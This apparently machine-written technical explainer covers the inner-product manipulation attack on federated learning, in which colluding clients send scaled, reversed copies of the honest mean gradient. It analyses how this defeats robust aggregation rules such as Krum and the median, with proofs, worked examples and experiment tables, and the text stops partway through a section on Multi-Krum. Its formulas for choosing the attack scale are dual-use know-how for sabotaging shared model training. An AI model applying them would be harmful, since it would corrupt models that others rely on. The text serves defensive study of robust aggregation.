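# The inner-product manipulation attack on robust aggregation in federated learning

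## Federated training and the aggregation rules under attack

Inner-product manipulation (IPM) is an attack on machine-learning models that many computers train together. The malicious participants send the coordinating server a reversed and rescaled copy of the honest participants' average update. If enough of it gets past the server's filter, the training step makes the model worse. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) published the attack against two filters with mathematical guarantees and showed that a malicious update can do damage without looking unusual.

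Federated learning trains one model on data that stay with their owners, for instance on phones or in hospitals. A server holds the model, and n clients (called workers in distributed computing papers) hold the data. Xie and colleagues studied a simpler version in which every client draws its examples from the same source. Much of the theory also relies on this assumption.

### One round of training

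The model at round t, written xₜ, is a list of d numbers called parameters, where d can run to billions. A loss function measures how badly the model does on given data, and its gradient is a list of d slopes, one per parameter. The gradient points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. A round goes as follows.

1. The server broadcasts xₜ to the clients.
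2. Client i draws a batch of examples from its own data, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch, and sends the resulting vector vᵢ to the server.
3. The server turns the n vectors into one by means of an aggregation rule, Aggr.
4. The server moves the model: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ · Aggr(v₁, …, vₙ), where the learning rate γ sets the length of the step.

If every client is honest, the usual rule is the plain average, (1/n) Σ vᵢ. Each honest vᵢ is an estimate of the true gradient g, the expected gradient of the loss at the current model.

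Federated averaging changes the second step. Sending d numbers over a phone connection after every batch is slow, so each client starts from xₜ and takes K gradient steps with a local learning rate η before sending anything. It then sends back either the resulting model or the difference Δᵢ, which is xₜ minus that model and equals η times the sum of the K gradients the client computed. The server averages the differences, usually giving more weight to clients with more data, and subtracts the result from xₜ. With K = 1 and equal weights, this is the round above with η in place of γ.

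It hardly matters to the aggregation rules whether a client sends its model or its update. All clients start from the same broadcast model xₜ, which cancels when the server compares them, so the distance between two clients' models equals the distance between their updates. Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*, part of an open-source framework for federated learning, accordingly measures distances between whole parameter vectors. *Bant*, a 2026 AAAI paper by Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, points out that only a few studies of robust training deal with local steps or with rounds in which some clients don't take part. Most proofs assume that every client sends one gradient in every round.

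### What the attackers can do

Of the n clients, f are Byzantine, meaning that they may send any vector. The name comes from the Byzantine generals problem in distributed computing, where some of the generals who must agree on a plan are traitors. A Byzantine client need not be malicious. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data among the causes, along with attackers.

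The proofs assume a worst case in which the Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule, collude, and see all the honest vectors before choosing their own. The server is honest but cannot tell which clients are Byzantine. Fewer than half of the n clients are Byzantine, because otherwise the server would have no honest majority to rely on. Xie and colleagues let the set of Byzantine clients change from round to round, while Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) keep it fixed in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. This difference matters for any defence that keeps a record of past rounds.

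Assuming an all-seeing adversary is cautious when proving that a defence works, because a defence that holds against it also holds against weaker opponents. The same assumption favours the attacker when judging an attack, because a real attacker who controls a few phones does not normally see what the other phones send.

### Why a plain average fails

One Byzantine client is enough to control an average. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove this as their Lemma 1, for any rule of the form Σ λᵢvᵢ with fixed non-zero weights λᵢ. Suppose that client n is Byzantine and wants the server to arrive at some vector U. It sends

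vₙ = (1/λₙ) · (U − λ₁v₁ − … − λₙ₋₁vₙ₋₁).

The honest terms cancel and the sum is U. For the plain average, every weight is 1/n, so the client sends nU minus the sum of the honest vectors.

Suppose four honest clients training a model with a single parameter send 0.6, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which have a mean of 1.0. A fifth client, the attacker, wants the average to be −9 and so sends 5 × (−9) − 4.0 = −49. The server then obtains (4.0 − 49)/5 = −9, a step in the wrong direction and nine times as long as it should be. The attacker needs to know the honest values only to make the average exactly −9, since any large negative number would do much the same harm.

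A value of −49 stands out among numbers close to 1, and the first robust rules exploit that. But Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, had already warned that moderately sized Byzantine vectors, which are hard to detect, can also significantly reduce performance.

### Rules that select whole vectors

Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluders can defeat an obvious fix, which is to output the received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. One colluder sends a vector so far away that it pulls the average of all n vectors far from the honest group, and the other sends that average. Since the average is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances, the rule selects the second vector.

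Their own rule, Krum, leaves the remote vectors out of the sum. For each client i the server finds the n − f − 2 other vectors nearest to vᵢ and computes the score

s(i) = Σ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖², summed over those n − f − 2 neighbours j.

Krum outputs the vector with the lowest score. An honest client has n − f − 1 honest peers, which is always enough to fill its list of neighbours, so a Byzantine vector enters the list only if it is closer than some honest vector. A Byzantine client has at most f − 1 Byzantine peers, so at least n − 2f − 1 of its neighbours must be honest. Krum requires n ≥ 2f + 3, which makes that number at least two. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, under this condition and if the honest vectors are accurate enough, Krum's expected output points in the same general direction as g.

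Krum keeps one client's vector and discards the rest. Multi-Krum instead averages the m vectors with the lowest scores, so it reduces to Krum when m = 1. The name covers slightly different procedures. Blanchard and colleagues select the m vectors one at a time, removing each selected vector and rerunning Krum on the rest, which requires n − m > 2f + 2. They also mention scoring once and taking the best m, which takes less computation, but they left the resilience of this version as an open question. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) prove that the single-scoring version is robust for m up to n − f, and report that practitioners prefer it to Krum. Their score for vᵢ uses the n − f nearest vectors, including vᵢ itself, which is one more neighbour than in the original rule, so the two definitions can select different vectors when there are few clients.

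### Rules that work coordinate by coordinate

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean both treat each of the d parameters separately. For parameter k, the coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of the n numbers that the clients sent. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and the f smallest of these numbers and averages the n − 2f that remain. Yin and colleagues analysed both rules for distributed training. Both rules need n ≥ 2f + 1, and when n = 2f + 1 the trimmed mean keeps only one number, the median. As long as honest clients are in the majority, each entry of the median lies between the smallest and the largest value that honest clients sent for it.

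The geometric median also generalises the median, but it treats each vector as a whole. It is the point z that minimises Σ ‖z − vᵢ‖, the sum of the distances to all n vectors. Every vector pulls on z equally hard, however far away it is. If the distances were squared, the minimiser would be the average, and each vector would pull in proportion to its distance. The geometric median also tolerates any f with n ≥ 2f + 1.

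Bulyan combines selection with trimming. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced it because of a weakness that grows with d. Honest vectors in a large model lie far apart, since small disagreements add up over all the parameters, and a Byzantine client can spend that whole distance on a single parameter without standing out. Bulyan therefore has two stages:

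1. The server runs Krum, sets the winner aside, runs Krum on the rest, and goes on until it has n − 2f vectors.
2. For each parameter it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median.

The second stage removes a vector's extreme entries even if the vector as a whole passed the first stage. This two-stage design requires a stricter limit, n ≥ 4f + 3. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) explains that this limit leaves more than 2f vectors for every run of Krum and an honest majority among the vectors that reach the second stage.

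The limits look similar on paper, but they differ a good deal for a given number of clients:

| Rule | Condition | Largest f when n = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | f = 0 | 0 |
| Krum | n ≥ 2f + 3 | 11 |
| Multi-Krum, with Krum's score computed once | n ≥ 2f + 3 | 11 |
| Coordinate-wise median | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 12 |
| Trimmed mean | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 12 |
| Geometric median | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 12 |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 5 |

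Xie and colleagues ran their experiments with 25 clients. They made 11 of them Byzantine when attacking Krum and 12 when attacking the median, the most that each rule is designed to tolerate.

### Krum and the median on five numbers

The five numbers given earlier, 0.6, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −49, show what these rules do well. Here n = 5 and f = 1, the smallest case that Krum allows, and each score uses 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 neighbours.

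| Value sent | Two nearest values | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 |
| 1.0 | 1.1 and 1.3 | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.3 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| −49 | 0.6 and 1.0 | 2,460.16 + 2,500 = 4,960.16 |

Krum returns 1.1, and the median is 1.0. The honest mean is also 1.0, so both rules come close to it, whereas the plain average gave −9. Sending a more extreme value doesn't help the attacker. If it sends −49,000 instead, the four honest scores and the median don't change. Both rules therefore work as intended against an attacker who relies only on large values.

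### Noise, batch size and differing data

The four honest clients in the example send different vectors because each computed its gradient on a different small sample of data, which gives only a rough estimate of the true gradient g. The noise S is the expected squared distance between one honest vector and the true gradient, S = E‖vᵢ − g‖².

A client can reduce the noise by using a larger batch. If its examples are independent, averaging over b of them divides S by b, so the typical distance from g shrinks by a factor of the square root of b. To halve that distance, a client must process four times as many examples per round. Averaging over clients helps in the same way, so the mean of n honest vectors has noise S/n. Krum loses this benefit because it outputs a single client's vector, which has roughly the noise of one client. Multi-Krum recovers part of the benefit.

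The rules also depend on how the noise is distributed, and can fail with no attacker present. Karimireddy and colleagues give a simple example in which an odd number of honest clients each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but Krum, the coordinate-wise median and Bulyan always return +1 or −1, however many clients there are. Their more realistic test used images of handwritten digits, half from one class, a quarter from the next, and so on. Gradients from the same class lie close together, so the rules treated honest gradients from rarer classes as outliers. They kept returning gradients from the two most common classes, and the model never learned the other eight.

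Larger batches do not cure heterogeneity, the differences between clients' expected gradients that arise because their data differ. A hospital that treats mostly elderly patients will send different updates from a children's hospital, even if both compute their gradients on every record they have. Writing gᵢ for the expected gradient of client i, Molodtsov and colleagues assume that for honest clients

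‖gᵢ − g‖² ≤ δ₁ + δ₂‖g‖²,

where g is the gradient of the loss over all clients' data. The constant δ₁ allows for a disagreement that remains even where g is zero, and δ₂ for one that grows and shrinks with g. The original analyses of Krum and the median have no such terms, because they take all honest vectors to be independent draws from one distribution. In federated learning that is seldom true, and a server that sees a vector far from the rest cannot tell from the distance alone whether it came from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data.

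## The attack vector and the sign it tries to reverse

Krum and the coordinate-wise median judge vectors by distance, but whether a training step helps depends mainly on direction. IPM attacks the direction.

### When a step lowers the loss

F is the loss and R is the aggregate. The server updates the model from xₜ to xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γR. The inner product ⟨g, R⟩ is the sum of gₖRₖ over all d parameters. It is positive when the angle between g and R is less than 90 degrees and negative when the angle is greater.

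The argument's one assumption is that the loss is smooth, meaning that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance the model moves: ‖∇F(x) − ∇F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for any two models x and y.

If the gradient stayed at g during the whole step, the loss would change by exactly −γ⟨g, R⟩. In fact the gradient drifts. After a fraction s of the step the model has moved a distance sγ‖R‖, so the gradient differs from g by at most Lsγ‖R‖. Adding up the effect of this drift from s = 0 to s = 1 gives at most (Lγ²/2)‖R‖², and therefore

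F(xₜ₊₁) ≤ F(xₜ) − γ⟨g, R⟩ + (Lγ²/2)‖R‖².

This is the descent inequality, which holds for any R, including one that an attacker has shaped. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) bases its convergence proof on this inequality.

Halving γ halves the middle term but quarters the last one, so for small steps the middle term wins. If ⟨g, R⟩ is positive, any learning rate below 2⟨g, R⟩/(L‖R‖²) lowers the loss. The drift can also work the other way by no more than the same amount, so

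F(xₜ₊₁) ≥ F(xₜ) − γ⟨g, R⟩ − (Lγ²/2)‖R‖².

If ⟨g, R⟩ is negative, any learning rate below 2|⟨g, R⟩|/(L‖R‖²) raises the loss, so the server cannot prevent this by taking a smaller step.

R also varies with the batches that the clients draw. Averaging over this randomness replaces R with E[R] in the middle term and ‖R‖² with E‖R‖² in the last. The direction of E[R] then determines whether small steps reduce the loss on average, while noise in R enlarges the last term.

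For a model with one parameter x and the loss F(x) = x²/2, the gradient is x. At x = 1 with a step size of γ = 0.1, an aggregate equal to the gradient moves the model to 0.9 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.405. An aggregate of −0.1 times the gradient moves it to 1.01 and raises the loss to about 0.510. One such step does little harm, but a hundred in a row multiply x by about 2.7 and raise the loss to about 3.7.

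### The attack in three steps

The honest mean is v̄ = (1/(n − f)) Σ vᵢ, summed over the honest clients. In every round of the attack:

1. The attacker obtains v̄, or estimates it.
2. It chooses a scale ε > 0.
3. All f Byzantine clients send the same vector, −εv̄.

The inner product of this vector with v̄ is −ε‖v̄‖², which is negative however small ε is. If the honest vectors have expectation g, the expected inner product with the true gradient is −ε‖g‖². In a single noisy round, v̄ may point away from g, so the reversed vector helps, but on average it does not.

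The scale ε changes the attack vector's length but not its direction. The vector lies (1 + ε)‖v̄‖ from the honest mean v̄, so even when ε is tiny, the distance is slightly more than ‖v̄‖. The vector is hard to distinguish from the honest ones only if they are scattered that widely.

Xie and colleagues omit the formula's minus sign in one remark, but include it in their proof and experiments. Implementers can also make a mistake when clients return whole models, because the attack reverses the honest clients' average update, Δ̄, rather than their average model. The Byzantine clients must return xₜ + εΔ̄, from which the server computes the update −εΔ̄.

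### What the attacker must know

The attacker needs only the mean of the honest vectors to construct −εv̄, even if it can see every one of them. Choosing a suitable ε can require more information. In Xie and colleagues' proof against Krum, the attacker also uses a lower bound on the distances between honest vectors.

An attacker without this access can estimate the mean from its own clients. *A Little Is Enough* introduced this idea for a different attack, assuming that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. To apply it to IPM, the attacker has its f clients compute ordinary gradients at xₜ on their own data, averages these into an estimate v̂, and sends −εv̂ in place of −εv̄.

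The accuracy of v̂ as an estimate of v̄ depends on the number of Byzantine clients, f. Both vectors have expectation g, and their expected squared distances from g are S/f and S/(n − f). If the batches are independent, the expected squared distance between v̂ and v̄ is the sum of these, nS/(f(n − f)). We calculated the typical distance for 25 clients, relative to that of a single honest vector from g. It is about 0.40 times as large with 11 Byzantine clients, 0.50 times with 5, and slightly more than 1 times with 1, so a lone attacker knows the honest mean only very roughly. The expected direction of the attack is the same in all three cases because v̂ always has expectation g.

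A Byzantine client can also use larger batches than the protocol prescribes. Eleven clients that double their batch size together estimate g with noise S/22, which is less than the S/14 in the mean of the 14 honest vectors. The attacker then reverses the true gradient more accurately than if it had read the honest clients' messages.

This method works poorly when the attacker's clients hold unusual data, because v̂ then approaches their own average gradient instead of g. Experiments often avoid the problem by giving the attacker the exact mean. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) assumes that Byzantine clients cannot observe honest clients' communications, but its experiments construct the attack from the honest clients' average. This tests a defence more severely than the paper's threat model requires,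 but does not show how well the attack works with an estimate.

### The effect on a plain average

Without a defence, the server adds n − f honest vectors, whose sum is (n − f)v̄, to f copies of −εv̄ and divides by n:

R = ((n − f − fε)/n) · v̄.

The aggregate still lies along v̄, and the attack only changes the factor in front. The factor becomes negative when ε exceeds (n − f)/f. For 25 clients the formula gives these values:

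| Byzantine clients f | ε needed to reverse the average | Factor at ε = 0.1 | Factor at ε = 1 | Factor at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 24 | 0.956 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 5 | above 4 | 0.78 | 0.60 | −1.20 |
| 11 | above 14/11, about 1.27 | 0.516 | 0.12 | −3.84 |
| 12 | above 13/12, about 1.08 | 0.472 | 0.04 | −4.28 |

As long as the Byzantine clients are a minority, the threshold is greater than 1, so sending −v̄ can never reverse a plain average. A small ε only slows training down, as a lower learning rate would. If the 11 clients sent zeros, the factor would be 14/25 = 0.56, and the attack at ε = 0.1 lowers it only to 0.516, so most of the slowdown comes from the missing honest vectors. If a rule that selects a single vector picks a Byzantine one, the aggregate is −εv̄ and the factor is −ε, so any positive ε reverses the direction.

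In the earlier example, where four honest values averaged 1.0, the attacker sent −49. This was the same attack with ε = 49, and it changed the average to −9. With ε = 0.1, the attacker sends −0.1 and the average is (4.0 − 0.1)/5 = 0.78.

Blanchard and colleagues had already tested Krum against a long reversed vector, which they called the "omniscient" attack, and Krum withstood it. Xie and colleagues point out that this attack is their own strategy with a large ε. Their new observation was that a small ε can be more dangerous to Krum.

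### Tolerance as a condition on direction

Xie and colleagues proposed judging an aggregation rule by the sign that the descent inequality singles out. Assuming that all honest vectors have expectation g, they call a rule tolerant if

⟨g, E[Aggr(v₁, …, vₙ)]⟩ ≥ 0,

where f of the n vectors are Byzantine. To show that a rule fails, it is enough to find one set of Byzantine vectors that makes the left side negative.

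"Fall of Empires" does not dispute the earlier theorems. It argues that a theorem can correctly bound the distance between the aggregate and the honest mean without guaranteeing that the loss goes down.

This fits the analysis of the median better than that of Krum. Blanchard and colleagues had defined resilience partly through direction. As Guerraoui and colleagues restate the definition, the expected output must satisfy

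⟨g, E[R]⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0

for some angle α between 0 and 90 degrees. This asks for more than a non-negative inner product. The dispute over Krum is therefore about the premise of its theorem, that honest vectors are accurate enough relative to the length of g, and about what happens when they are not.

The newer condition also does not guarantee learning. A rule that always returns the zero vector satisfies it, since the inner product is then 0, but the model never moves. Nor does the condition limit the length of R, so a rule could point the right way on average and still raise the loss through the last term of the descent inequality. The older definition also limits length, by bounding E‖R‖² and two higher moments in terms of the corresponding moments of an honest vector. Xie and colleagues' condition is best read as a minimum requirement, because a rule that violates it raises the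 loss on average when steps are small.

### How "A Little Is Enough" differs

In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg presented an attack, now known as ALIE, that also hides among the honest vectors. For each parameter k, it takes the mean v̄ₖ and the standard deviation σₖ of the values, estimated from the attacker's own clients if necessary. Every Byzantine client then sends v̄ₖ + zσₖ. The attacker chooses z in two steps:

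1. It computes s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f, the number of honest clients it needs on its side to form a majority.
2. It takes the largest z for which a normally distributed value has a probability below (n − s)/n of lying less than z standard deviations above the mean.

In the paper's example, 24 of 50 clients are Byzantine, so s = 2, the probability is 48/50 = 0.96, and z = 1.75. If at least two honest clients send even larger values, the Byzantine value becomes the median. According to the paper, this should happen with high probability. That estimate looks too optimistic, because the formula counts 4% of all 50 clients, although only 26 are honest. A calculation made for this report, assuming independent normal values, shows that two or more of the 26 exceed the Byzantine value for only about 28% of parameters. For the other parameters, the median still lands near the top of the honest values, so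 the attack is only slightly weaker.

ALIE shifts every parameter by an amount that depends on the noise, regardless of the gradient's direction. Suppose the honest mean is v̄ = (0.1, −0.1), both standard deviations are 1, and z = 1. ALIE sends (1.1, 0.9), whose inner product with v̄ is 0.11 − 0.09 = +0.02. IPM with ε = 0.1 sends (−0.01, 0.01), whose inner product with v̄ is −0.002. Only IPM produces a negative inner product here, although ALIE can also produce one when v̄ has other signs.

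The ALIE vector does damage through its size. Its squared length is 2.02, about a hundred times that of v̄, so if the server adopts it, the last term of the descent inequality becomes much larger. Shifts in the same direction every round also add up. Karimireddy and colleagues stress that gradient noise hides a perturbation in any single round, but over many rounds the perturbations can carry the model far off course.

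### One template, several scales

Later papers often write both attacks as v̄ + ζa, where a is the attack vector and ζ ≥ 0 its scale. ALIE uses a = −σ, the vector of standard deviations with its sign reversed, and ζ plays the part of z. (Subtracting the shift instead of adding it makes no difference to the idea.) IPM uses a = −v̄, so the clients send (1 − ζ)v̄ and

ε = ζ − 1.

The two scales, ε and ζ, are easy to confuse. Guerraoui and colleagues set ζ = 1.1 for the attack they call "empire", which corresponds to ε = 0.1. Mistaking 1.1 for ε would make the attack vector eleven times as long. Any ζ below 1 gives a shortened copy of the honest mean that still points in the same direction.

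| Source | Name of the attack | Vector sent | Scale ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Inner product manipulation | −εv̄ | ε |
| Guerraoui and colleagues | Empire | (1 − ζ)v̄ with ζ = 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Xiang and colleagues | BitFlip | (1 − ζ)v̄ with ζ = 2 | 1 |
| Xiang and colleagues | Inner product manipulation | (1 − ζ)v̄, with ζ searched for each round | ζ − 1 |

Bit-flipping in this sense is therefore IPM with ε = 1, even when a paper lists them as separate attacks. In the papers by Guerraoui and Xiang, which combine robustness with privacy, ε instead stands for the privacy budget, a measure of how much the output may reveal about the data.

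The meaning of the name also varies between papers. Xie and colleagues introduced "inner product manipulation" for any attack that makes the inner product negative, and tested −εv̄ as one example. Karimireddy and colleagues apply the name to ALIE as well, because both attacks hide small perturbations in the honest clients' noise. Here IPM means only −εv̄. Citations date Xie and colleagues' paper to either 2019 or 2020, because the conference was in 2019 but its proceedings are dated 2020.

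## How small reversed vectors win Krum's selection

Krum outputs the vector with the lowest score, so the attacker only needs −εv̄ to have that score for the step to go the wrong way on average. The attacker's f vectors are identical, so the distances between them are zero, which helps keep their scores low.

### An example with nine values

Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a one-parameter model. Six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which have a mean of about 0.217. Three Byzantine clients all send −0.1, so ε is about 0.46. With n = 9 and f = 3, each score uses four neighbours.

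| Value sent | Four nearest values | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (three copies) | −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.02 | 0 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.0144 = 0.0244 |
| 0 | 0.02, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.0004 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.0304 |
| 0.02 | 0, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.0004 + 3 × 0.0144 = 0.0436 |
| 0.14 | 0.02, 0.26, 0, 0.38 | 0.1060 |
| 0.26 | 0.14, 0.38, 0.02, 0.5 | 0.1440 |
| 0.38 | 0.26, 0.5, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.2160 |
| 0.5 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.4320 |

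Krum outputs −0.1 because its score, 0.0244, is lower than the best honest score, 0.0304. Two of a Byzantine value's four neighbours are copies of it and add nothing to its score, whereas every neighbour of an honest value adds to its score.

The copies also count as neighbours of nearby honest values, which limits how small ε can be in this example. A calculation made for this text shows that Krum selects the attacker's value if it lies between −0.04 and −0.22 (ε between about 0.18 and 1.02). If the copies are closer to zero than −0.04, they lower the score of the honest value 0 so much that Krum selects it, and the model stays still instead of moving the wrong way. If they are beyond −0.22, Krum selects the honest value 0.14, which has a score of 0.1060.

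### What the theorem proves

Theorem 2 in "Fall of Empires" extends the argument to vectors. It takes the largest f that Krum tolerates, so n = 2f + 3, and makes three assumptions:

- Every honest vector lies within a distance ‖v̄‖ of the honest mean v̄.
- Any two honest vectors lie at least β apart, for some β > 0.
- The attacker chooses ε small enough that ε‖v̄‖ ≤ β.

The proof compares the highest score that a Byzantine vector can have with the lowest score that an honest one can have.

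1. Each score uses n − f − 2 = f + 1 neighbours. A Byzantine vector has f − 1 identical peers at distance zero, so only two honest neighbours add to its score.
2. The vector −εv̄ lies (1 + ε)‖v̄‖ from the honest mean, and no honest vector lies more than ‖v̄‖ from that mean. Each of the two honest neighbours is therefore at most (2 + ε)‖v̄‖ away, and the Byzantine score is at most 2(ε + 2)²‖v̄‖².
3. An honest vector is at least β, and so at least ε‖v̄‖, from every other honest vector. It is also at least (1 + ε)‖v̄‖ − ‖v̄‖ = ε‖v̄‖ from the Byzantine ones. Its score is therefore at least (n − f − 2)ε²‖v̄‖².
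4. The Byzantine vector wins if its upper bound is below the honest lower bound, which means

n − f > 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2.

Krum then outputs −εv̄, whose expectation is −εg. As clients join, the bound on the honest score grows while the bound on the Byzantine score stays the same, so with enough clients Krum must select the attacker's vector.

However, the theorem requires many clients. The right-hand side of the condition is 20 for ε = 1, 52 for ε = 0.5 and 884 for ε = 0.1, which means at least 885 honest clients and 882 Byzantine ones in the last case. With the 14 honest clients in Xie and colleagues' experiment, the condition holds only if ε is greater than about 1.38. Krum nevertheless failed at ε = 1 and at smaller values, so the theorem is valid as an existence result but does not explain the experiment.

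The theorem's assumptions also cannot all hold in one dimension. The honest values would have to fit into an interval of length 2|v̄| with gaps of at least ε|v̄| between them, so there could be at most 2/ε + 1 values. For ε = 1 that is three, but the theorem requires more than 20. The nine-value example breaks two of the assumptions, since 0.5 is too far from the mean and 0 and 0.02 are too close together. Xie and colleagues say that their assumptions are sufficient but not necessary.

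The theorem's first assumption limits the noise to a moderate level. It places every honest client's vector within ‖v̄‖ of the honest mean v̄, so none can have a negative inner product with v̄. With few clients, the attack works for a different reason, which appears when the noise is high.

### Why noise favours a short vector

The following approximation, made for this text, starts from the noise S of a single honest vector. Two independent honest vectors each have their own noise, so

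‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² ≈ 2S.

The reversed vector −εv̄ has almost no noise of its own, because v̄ averages over all the honest clients and a small ε shrinks what remains. Its squared distance from an honest vector is therefore about

S + (1 + ε)²‖g‖².

If the gradient g is short compared with the noise, the reversed vector −εv̄ is closer to each honest vector than the honest vectors are to one another. This is because the honest vectors form a cloud around g, and −εv̄ lies near the middle of that cloud, where there are no honest vectors.

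Of the n − f − 2 neighbours in a Byzantine vector's score, f − 1 are copies, so n − 2f − 1 are honest. An honest vector's neighbours cost about 2S each. The attacker wins when

(n − 2f − 1)(S + (1 + ε)²‖g‖²) < 2S(n − f − 2),

which simplifies to

(1 + ε)²‖g‖² < S(n − 3)/(n − 2f − 1).

When the reversed vectors lie closer than 2S, they also enter the honest vectors' lists and lower those scores, but the attacker still wins.

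With n = 25 and f = 11, two of a Byzantine vector's 12 nearest neighbours are honest, and Krum selects the vector while (1 + ε)²‖g‖² is below about 11S. With f = 5, 14 of its 18 nearest neighbours are honest, and the limit falls to about 1.57S. Even with a single Byzantine client, whose vector has no copies, the limit is about S.

Reversing v̄ and scaling it by ε does the same to the noise left in it, which adds (2ε + ε²)S/(n − f) to the squared distance. This term matters when ε is large, so the next table includes it. The table gives the noise-to-signal ratio, S/‖g‖², above which Krum selects the reversed vector among 25 clients.

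| Scale ε | f = 11 | f = 5 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 1.49 | 2.37 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 2.81 | 4.57 |
| 10 | 50 | never | never |

"Small" in this attack means small relative to the noise. Reducing ε far below 0.1 gains the attacker little, because the factor 1 + ε cannot fall below 1. It also weakens the attack, because a selected reversed vector raises the loss by only about γε‖g‖². The attacker does best with the largest ε at which Krum still selects the reversed vector, and that limit rises as the gradient shrinks during training.

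The approximation assumes that honest clients draw from the same data, that their noise is independent and equally strong, and that the attacker knows v̄. It also assumes that the noise spreads over many parameters, so that all pairs of honest vectors are nearly the same distance apart. This is false in one dimension, where a few honest values usually fall close together and score well. Even in a large model, an honest client with much less noise than the others could win. The table is therefore a rough guide to when Krum fails.

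### Experiments with Krum

Xie and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer on 25 clients, each with a batch size of 50. After some initial training, they replaced 11 randomly chosen gradients with −εv̄ in every round. They ran each experiment ten times and averaged the results.

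The experiments used ε = 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 10. Krum failed at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood the attack at 10. The approximation would produce this pattern if the noise-to-signal ratio were between about 0.37 and 50 for most of training.

Length also explains why Krum withstood the reversed vector in the earlier test by Blanchard and colleagues. Krum rejects a reversed vector that is long enough, however noisy the gradients. With 11 of 25 clients Byzantine, that means ε above roughly 11.4 under the approximation. A shorter vector might well have succeeded in their tests. The conference reviews of their paper mention honest clients with batches of three examples, a choice that one reviewer called arbitrary. Such small batches make gradients very noisy, which is the condition that lets a short reversed vector win Krum's selection.

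Later experiments in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) used fewer attackers, with 5 of 20 clients Byzantine. They compared ε = 0.5 with ε = 100 on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Clients sent either one gradient per round or the result of 50 local steps. In the skewed version of the data, each client lacked some of the classes. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score about 10.

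| Data | Sent each round | Krum, no attack | Krum, ε = 0.5 | Krum, ε = 100 | Plain average, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One gradient | 96.0 | 88.6 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| MNIST | 50 local steps | 95.2 | 93.6 | 95.4 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | One gradient | 67.5 | 58.2 | 50.6 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 local steps | 72.0 | 54.5 | 72.3 | 76.2 |
| MNIST, skewed | One gradient | 78.6 | 52.3 | 81.5 | 95.4 |
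| MNIST, skewed | 50 local steps | 73.1 | 42.0 | 74.8 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-10, skewed | One gradient | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 79.4 |
| CIFAR-10, skewed | 50 local steps | 27.1 | 10.0 | 21.5 | 56.9 |

The short reversed vector harmed Krum more than the long one in six of the eight settings. In another, Krum learned nothing even without an attack. The exception is CIFAR-10 with one gradient per round, where accuracy fell to 50.6% at ε = 100. Krum should have rejected vectors that long, so selecting them probably didn't cause the drop. Accuracy in this setting may vary a good deal between runs, since it was 60.3% under random noise, which Krum should also reject.

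With ε = 0.5, the plain average did better than Krum in every setting. Five attackers among 20 clients need ε above 3 to reverse the average, so at 0.5 they only slow training. At ε = 100, the plain average's accuracy fell to about 10% in every setting.

When clients had similar data, Krum lost less accuracy than against the 11 attackers in the earlier experiment. This fits the approximation, by which 5 attackers among 20 clients need a noise-to-signal ratio of at least about 1.25 to win selection at ε = 0.5. Under these conditions, the attack may win only some rounds. Li and colleagues also varied the number of attackers on CIFAR-10 with local steps and found that even a small fraction of attackers harmed Krum at ε = 0.5.

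### Multi-Krum dilutes the attack

Multi-Krum uses the same scores but averages the m best vectors. The f Byzantine copies have identical scores, so if one of them ranks first, they all do. When m is at most f, the output is still −εv̄. When m is larger, honest vectors fill the remaining m − f places. If those vectors average roughly v̄, the aggregate is

R ≈ ((m − f − fε)/m) · v̄.

It points the wrong way only when ε exceeds (m − f)/f. The original procedure reruns Krum after each selection, so it admits the copies one at a time. As copies leave the pool, those that remain have fewer identical neighbours and honest scores fall, so the last copy needs somewhat more noise to win. The table applies the formula to 25 clients and assumes that every copy is selected.

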